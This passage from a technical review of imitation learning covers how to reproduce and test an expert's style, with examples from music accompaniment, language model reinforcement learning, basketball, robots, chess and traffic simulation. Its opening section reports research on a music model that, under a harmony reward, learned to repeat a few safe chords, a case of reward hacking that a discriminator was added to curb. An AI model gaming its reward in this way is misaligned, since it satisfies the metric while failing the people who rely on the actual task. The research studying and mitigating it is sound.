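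#### A discriminator for whole sequences

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) uses a discriminator to keep a model's chords varied. The model accompanies a melody that a musician is improvising, without knowing the next note. When trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for harmony, it learned to repeat a few safe chords. The researchers therefore added a second reward, $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a chord sequence came from real music.

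The discriminator scores the complete sequence, so it can detect repetition that no single chord would reveal. It receives only the chords, not the melody, which is meant to help it work with unfamiliar melodies. To keep the discriminator from improving much faster than the policy, the researchers first update it once for every five policy updates. After 200 steps, they update it only while the average reward it has recently given the policy is above 1, which corresponds to an estimate of about 0.63.

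In simulations, the discriminator restored much of the lost variety while keeping the harmony, and an otherwise identical model without it remained repetitive. Twelve experienced musicians rated the new system higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and sense of control. The earlier system was trained on less data and without a bonus for randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator. Wu and colleagues tested only chords, but sentence rhythm in prose poses a similar problem, which a discriminator given whole texts could in principle detect.

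#### Rewarding progress through a reference solution

Some expert texts are worth following for their substance rather than their wording. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) divide one reference solution to each problem into intermediate results. An existing language model, without further training, counts how many of these results the learner's text has reached, and the reward for each segment of the text is the increase in that count. Reaching the final answer counts as reaching every result, including any the learner skipped. With five results, a learner that reaches two in its first segment, none in its second and the answer in its third receives rewards of 2, 0 and 3.

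Fu and colleagues note that different choices of what counts as a result give a range of methods. If every token counts, the method is close to token-by-token imitation, and if only the final answer counts, it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Choices between these two reward the model for matching the substance of the expert's solution but let the style vary.

The new method helps most on long problems. On the hardest synthetic mathematics problems, its success rate was 19.1%, compared with 9.1% when only the final answer was rewarded. On the easiest ones, rewarding only the final answer did slightly better. The gains were smaller on real competition problems, and on AIME25 the new method scored 53.5%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

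Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference solutions reduced the share of AIME25 problems the model solved in one attempt from 51.0% to 9.8%. The share of training problems it solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 29.2% to 60.9%. A different model had written the solutions, so the fine-tuned model was copying reasoning that it couldn't reliably continue on new problems.

### Does a large model already capture style?

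One objection to all these methods is that a large enough model, trained on enough tokens, will learn style anyway. This is correct in theory, as it is for any policy that sees the whole history. Llama 3 models without instruction training also support the objection, since they used most grammatical features at nearly human rates.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, provide evidence on both sides. They gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and asked for a continuation in the same style. Each continuation was scored on six scales, such as how narrative a text is, which combine 67 grammatical and lexical features. They then compared the change in style from the opening to the continuation with the change between two parts of the same human text. This comparison is necessary because human writing also changes in style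 as it goes on, with the later parts of these texts noticeably more informational than the openings.

Some models reproduced the original style very closely. Most produced texts with denser information and more explicit references than the originals, but had little trouble matching how narrative the originals were. Milička and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a style convincingly with the right choice of model, prompt and settings.

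Size alone doesn't seem to close the gap. In the comparison by Reinhart and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had much the same grammatical patterns as the 8-billion-parameter version. Newer models still have recognisable styles of their own. When *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (2026) prompted six models to imitate individual reviewers, the reviews still formed a separate cluster for each model. These clusters don't measure how far each model is from the authors it imitates, and prompting is a weaker test than fine-tuning on an author's work.

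The translation results from Jelassi and colleagues are the clearest sign that the token loss can miss something. Supervised fine-tuning improved the cross-entropy from 1.870 to 1.782 but worsened the feature loss from 0.637 to 0.690. The model got better at predicting human translations one token at a time, while its own four-token continuations moved further from them. The model had about a billion parameters and the features didn't measure style, so the result may not hold for a large model and an author's voice.

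This evidence suggests that much of the style gap comes from instruction training, and less from token prediction itself. An engineer with plenty of text by one author should therefore start with a model without instruction training, fine-tune it on that text, and compare long samples with the author's writing on sentence length, pronoun rates and favourite phrases. Feature matching or a discriminator is worth the much greater effort if a gap remains, or if later reinforcement learning would otherwise shift the style away from the author's again.

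## Labelling styles and testing whether they were reproduced

Recordings of driving, sport or housework usually come from many people. Suppose half of the drivers approach a junction at 30 km/h and half at 50, and a policy chooses its target speed from a single camera image. A policy that minimises squared error will approach at 40, a speed none of the drivers chose. If it instead learns the probabilities correctly, it will switch between 30 and 50 from one image to the next. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning* that cloning mixed recordings tends to produce an average, while adversarial imitation tends to reproduce only some of the styles.

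The simplest remedy is to give the policy a style label, such as "fast" or "slow", as an extra input. For the pianist with two tempos, the label also replaces the memory that the policy lacks. If the engineer labels every recorded phrase and chooses the label for each new phrase by coin toss, a clone given only the position and the label plays exactly as the pianist does.

### Labels from short programs

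Labelling thousands of recordings by hand is expensive. Zhan, Tseng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Calibratable Policies using Programmatic Style-Consistency*, use labelling functions instead, which are short programs that compute a property of a trajectory and return a category. For a basketball player's path $\tau$ from position $s_1$ to $s_{T+1}$, the function

$$\lambda(\tau)=\mathbf{1}\{\|s_{T+1}-s_1\|>c\}$$

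returns 1 if the player ended up more than a distance $c$ from the start, and 0 otherwise.

The same program can check the learner. The engineer requests a style $y$, generates a rollout and applies the program to it. Style-consistency is the share of rollouts that get the requested label. Zhan and colleagues add the failures to the cloning loss:

$$L_{\text{imitation}}+\mathbb{E}_{y,\;\tau\sim\pi(\cdot\mid y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\lambda(\tau)\neq y\}\right].$$

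The program outputs discrete categories, so it doesn't show how to improve a rollout that narrowly misses the intended label. The method therefore trains one network to approximate the program and another to predict how each action changes the state. It then generates simulated rollouts and backpropagates the labelling error through both networks to every action.

The researchers tested this on 500,000 recorded paths of professional basketball players. The table shows style-consistency in percent, with three categories for each property.

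| | Speed | Displacement | Destination | Direction | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label as input only | 83 | 72 | 82 | 77 | 61 |
| With the style-consistency loss | 95 | 96 | 97 | 97 | 81 |

When they requested five properties at once, with four categories each, the new loss raised the share of rollouts that matched all five from 21% to 55%. Guessing would match all five about once in 1,000 tries. On a simulated running robot with two categories per property, consistency rose from 59–68% to 77–80%.

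The gain came with some loss of accuracy in imitation. The probability density that the policy gave to recorded actions fell by about 10% in basketball and 27% on the robot (geometric averages). On the robot, longer training recovered some of this loss but sometimes lowered consistency slightly. The method was fairly robust to faulty labels. When the researchers corrupted some labels, consistency fell by a smaller percentage than the share of labels that were wrong.

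A policy can satisfy the program without reproducing the style the engineer had in mind. For example, a program that labels players "slow" by their average speed can give that label to a player who alternates between sprinting and stopping, so it also has to count stops if they matter to the style.

### Weighting the steps where style shows

Drivers who overtake on the left and drivers who overtake on the right behave alike until they reach a slower car. Cloning with a label as input still gives every step equal weight, so most of the loss comes from stretches where the label makes no difference. Yang and colleagues weight each step by

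$$\frac{p(z\mid s,a)}{p(z)},$$

where $z$ is the style of the run. With two equally common styles, an action that both groups take equally often has a weight of 1. An action that comes from left-overtakers 90% of the time has a weight of 1.8 in their recordings and 0.2 in the others. A neural network estimates the ratio.

On the same basketball data, this raised average agreement with the requested label from 80% to 92% for destination and from 68% to 81% for curvature. Zhan and colleagues had already reached 97% and 81%, but the newer study left their style-consistency loss out of its comparison. The two studies may also have defined the categories differently, so it isn't clear which method is better. In recordings of people playing three Atari games, the weighting did best for styles defined by position or firing rate. It did slightly worse than an existing model that takes the label as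 input when the style was how widely a player roamed.

The weighting also exaggerates styles. The weighted loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities are proportional to $p(a\mid s,z)\,p(z\mid s,a)$. Suppose left-overtakers go left 80% of the time and right-overtakers 20%. The copy of a left-overtaker then goes left with probability $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or 94%. This improves its agreement with the label but overstates the driver's preference for the left.

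### Planning ahead to reach a style

A humanoid lying on the floor must get up before it can run, and perhaps no recording shows it doing both. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026) combine pieces of different recordings to solve this problem. They apply the labelling function to a short window around each step, so one recording can contain several styles.

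Their method, SCIQL, gives a reward of 1 at every step with the requested label and 0 elsewhere. Offline reinforcement learning then estimates how much time the learner could spend in that style after each recorded action. This works even for recordings that never show the style, because they may lead to a state from which another recording goes on to show it. Finally, SCIQL trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{\beta A^\lambda}$. The style advantage $A^\lambda$ measures how much better an action is for the style than the usual choice in that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this advantage affects the weight.

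To improve the task score as well, the researchers replace $A^\lambda$ in the weight with

$$A^\lambda+\sigma(A^\lambda)\,A^r,$$

where $A^r$ is the advantage for the task and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the task advantage is 1, it adds 0.88 for an action with a style advantage of 2, but only 0.12 for an action with a style advantage of −2. The task score therefore matters mostly among actions that suit the style.

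In the table, the first number is the percentage of steps in the requested style, and the second is the task score on a scale of 0 to 100.

| | Style only | Style first | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a circle | 75 / 7 | 72 / 69 | 48 / 89 |
| Running robot, styles change during a run | 79 / 51 | 78 / 58 | 42 / 85 |
| Running robot, short recordings | 78 / 47 | 61 / 70 | 34 / 80 |

On these tasks, policies cloned with the label as input spent 52% to 59% of their steps in the requested style, compared with about 30% for policies cloned without it. On a humanoid that started in a lying position, SCIQL reached 84%, compared with 47% for cloning with the label and 45% for the weighting method of Yang and colleagues.

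Putting style first greatly improved performance on the circle task and barely reduced the style score, but on the short recordings it lowered the style score by 17 points. Some conflict between task and style is unavoidable because the robot's task is to run fast and some of the requested styles are slow.

Most of the robot's labels describe its state at a single moment, such as its speed or torso height. One of the circle labels is closer to tempo because it measures how evenly the path curves over a 51-step window. SCIQL produced the requested evenness on only 59% of steps in one dataset and 40% in the other, where guessing gives 33%. SCIQL also maximises the time spent in a style, so if the expert moves fast 70% of the time, a learner asked for "fast" will try to move fast all the time.

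Styles don't always have to be labelled in advance. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression*, compress each recording into a list of numbers from which a policy can reconstruct the actions, but the numbers may not correspond to any style an engineer could name. The researchers judge the policies by their return, which is a poor measure of style.

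### Why return can't measure style

The Atari results of Yang and colleagues show that the return can reveal little about a policy's style. In Alien, policies trained for four different position styles averaged between 416 and 500 points, with standard deviations of 160 to 212. Ordinary cloning without labels averaged 461, but it produced the requested style only 23% of the time, about as often as guessing. In Space Invaders, policies that fired rarely, moderately or often scored 95, 208 and 271. Ordinary cloning also scored 208, the same as the moderate policy, but it could have reached that score by blending all three styles.

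Choosing the policy with the highest return can even favour one that follows the requested style poorly. In the robot task with changing styles, Petitbois and colleagues also tested an earlier method, SORL. At its most task-oriented setting, SORL scored 83 on the task but spent only 31% of steps in the requested style, about the same as cloning without labels (30%).

The main weakness of the published evidence on imitation is that most papers, including the one on Successor Feature Matching, report return. A high return is evidence that the learner can do the task, but a policy with the wrong style can also earn the maximum return.

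### A test procedure

A direct test of style needs recordings that the engineer has kept out of training.

1. **Fix the properties before training.** Write a program for each one, such as the length of a phrase or the number of tempo changes, and decide how large a difference would matter to the people who rely on it.
2. **Hold some out of the objective.** If training matches the average length and the share of fast notes, use the number of tempo changes only in the test. The pianist's clone passes on both trained properties and fails on the third.
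3. **Generate rollouts.** Start them in the same situations as the recordings, and let the policy sample its actions, because always choosing the most likely one removes variation that the expert had.
4. **Compare whole distributions.** The pianist's clone matches her average phrase length but not how much the lengths vary.
5. **Measure the noise floor.** Split the expert's recordings into two halves and calculate the distance between them. Repeat this with many random splits, then compare an equally large set of rollouts with one half. Keep recordings from the same session together, since they tend to resemble each other.
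6. **Add a blind judgement.** Show people pairs of runs, one by the expert and one by the learner, and ask which is the expert's. With 100 pairs, someone who is guessing will usually be right between 40 and 60 times.

The number of rollouts the test needs depends largely on which property it checks. The pianist always keeps a steady tempo, while the four-note clone keeps one with probability 1/8 in each rollout and with probability 1/512 in three rollouts in a row. A handful of rollouts is therefore enough to tell them apart.

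Phrase length is much less efficient. The Wasserstein distance between the pianist's phrase lengths and the clone's is 1.25 seconds, but two sets of 20 of the pianist's own phrases differ by about 0.5 seconds on average, because one set usually contains more fast phrases. In about 4% of splits, they differ by more than 1.25 seconds.

Rare faults take more runs to detect, whichever property is being tested. A clone that breaks the tempo in 5% of phrases has an 86% chance of playing three phrases without a fault, and an engineer needs 59 phrases for a 95% chance of catching it. Only occasions when a convention applies count as tests of it. If a driving policy takes its turn correctly at 300 merges in a row, its true rate of pushing in is probably below 1%, but driving 300 kilometres on an empty road would provide no evidence about that rate.

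A classifier can replace the human judge if the engineer trains it on some runs and tests it on others. As a control, the engineer also needs to train the same kind of classifier to distinguish two of the expert's own sessions. If this second classifier succeeds, it may be using the background noise or the camera angle instead of the style.

### Recognising a chess player

Chess provides the best evidence that individual style is measurable. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) fine-tuned a separate model for each of 400 players and attributed unseen games to the player whose model predicted the moves best. With 100 games, this method identified the right player 98.3% of the time. Each model was only 4–5% more accurate on its own player than on others, but small differences add up over many moves. Using only the blunders raised the accuracy to 98.9%, so players seem to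 be most recognisable by their mistakes.

*Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) removed the first 15 moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and still used 100 games to pick the right player out of 2,844 candidates 86% of the time. Newer models can recognise players who were not in their main training data. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) reports 87.6% accuracy from 100 games, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reports 89% from about 20 games among 1,100 candidates. Those 1,100 players came from eleven skill levels, so differences in skill probably made them easier to identify.

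All these figures are for games people played. To test an imitator, the engineer would have it play complete games and check whether the classifier attributes them to the player the imitator was meant to copy.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, measured how closely models imitated 16 chess champions. They described each move by the board before and after it, and compressed this description to a point on a 15-by-15 grid. They then compared how often the players' and models' moves fell in each cell, using a measure based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

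| | Same move as the champion | Distance from the champion |
|---|---|---|
| The champion's own held-out games | – | 0.046 |
| Maia-2, a general model of human play | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 fine-tuned on the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuned model with a short search | 26.3% | 0.101 |

The noise floor, which is the distance between a champion's training games and held-out games, was at most 0.069. Two different champions were always at least 0.101 apart. On average, the best imitator is about as far from its target as the two most similar champions are from each other.

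Adding the search reduced the distance but nearly halved the share of matching moves. The researchers warn that the search and the compression may just smooth the distribution, which would lower the distance without better reproducing the style. One check would be whether each imitator is closer to its own champion than to the other 15.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) develops a more general measure for video games, called playstyle distance. It groups similar situations into discrete states and compares the actions two players choose in the states they share. The result depends heavily on what counts as a state. If the state is only the position in the phrase, the distance between the pianist and her memoryless clone is zero.

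### Predicting thinking time

Chess is also a rare case where tempo can be measured directly. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), predicts how many seconds a person would think before each move. But it doesn't receive the time left on the clock, and some opponents complained that it took too long to move when only one move made sense.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) adds both players' clocks, the time control and the time spent on the last eight moves to a model's inputs. The thinking time the model predicts also depends on the move, so it can predict a short time for an obvious recapture and a long one for a dangerous sacrifice. Dziwniel and Lu compared it with an almost identical model without the time inputs, on about 1.5 million positions from online games. "Time trouble" means having less than 5%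 of the starting time left.

| | People | With time inputs | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same move as the person, all positions | – | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Same move as the person, time trouble | – | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| Average error in thinking time | – | 2.33 s | 3.45 s |
| Average thinking time, time trouble | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 3.1 s |
| Blunders, time trouble | 11.6% | 11.4% | 9.5% |

Time inputs make little difference in the first row, but the other rows show that the model without them spends far too long on moves in time trouble and plays too well. When the researchers kept the positions the same but gave the model with time inputs values that suggested plenty of time, its blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0%, so the clock itself was causing the difference. A larger version matched 56.8% of moves, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3, the strongest earlier model.

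These are some of the best results on tempo, but they come from positions that people had reached, so they don't show whether the model would keep a human tempo through a whole game of its own. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet run a blind test with human opponents.

### Realism scores for simulated traffic

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge does test rollouts. According to *ECoSim* (2026), a model simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds, 32 times for each recorded scene. The score gives extra weight to collisions and covers nine features, which *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) divides into movement, interaction with others and position on the map. For each feature, the 32 rollouts form a histogram, and the model scores well if the recorded value falls where the histogram is high.

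*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that its model, which lets the user adjust how the simulated drivers behave, scored 0.7145 on the 2025 test, compared with 0.7855 for SMART-R1, one of the leading models. Most of the top-ranked models have no such controls. The adjustable model loses points mainly through collisions and leaving the road, which fits with errors building up over the eight seconds.

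Here too, a more realistic policy can be less competent. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares policies that learned to drive by self-play with SMART, which learned from 52 days of human driving. SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more and completed fewer journeys. Pure self-play scored 0.68, and self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour scored 0.725.

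In the pianist example, if such a score uses the length of each note as its feature, even a perfect copy of her gives each recorded length a probability of only one half, because half of her phrases are fast. A realistic model can therefore score well below 1, so its score should be compared with the score that real behaviour would get. The memoryless clone also gives every recorded note a probability of one half, so it gets the same score as the perfect copy. The traffic score includes acceleration, so it can detect unnatural changes of speed from one moment to the next, but it is less suited to detecting longer patterns, such as taking turns.

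The score also covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds measures for everything that moves. The score doesn't check whether a driver shows a requested style, either. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), simulated drivers set to "aggressive" generally drove faster and overtook more, but in some scenes they did not behave as requested. Applying a labelling function to the rollouts would show how often this happens.

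### How tests mislead

*RLFTSim* (2026) fine-tunes simulated drivers directly on the Waymo realism score, so a higher score afterwards shows that the training worked but is weaker evidence of realism in general. *Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of time to collision, peak acceleration and relative speed with those in real driving logs. Its method reduced the difference by 85% compared with the best earlier system, but the training reward used the same three features. A stronger test would measure something that played no part in training, such as how often drivers let someone merge.

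A classifier can tell clones from humans by artefacts in the data. For example, the chess site Lichess exports its clock times in whole seconds, so a classifier could recognise a clone that moves after 1.3 seconds from the decimal alone, even if its rhythm were humanlike. The engineer should put rollouts and recordings through the same rounding, frame rate and file format before comparing them.

With too few demonstrations, a clone may pass simply because the test can't recognise anyone. The method that had recognised 98.3% of chess players recognised 11% when it was given 10 games instead of 100, and only the later moves. The kind of player also matters. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which builds language models that play like particular grandmasters, warns that a common method of recognising players breaks down under the conditions in which those models work. Before testing the learner,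 the engineer should therefore run the test on recordings of a different person doing the same task. If that person passes as the expert, the test needs more recordings or better properties.
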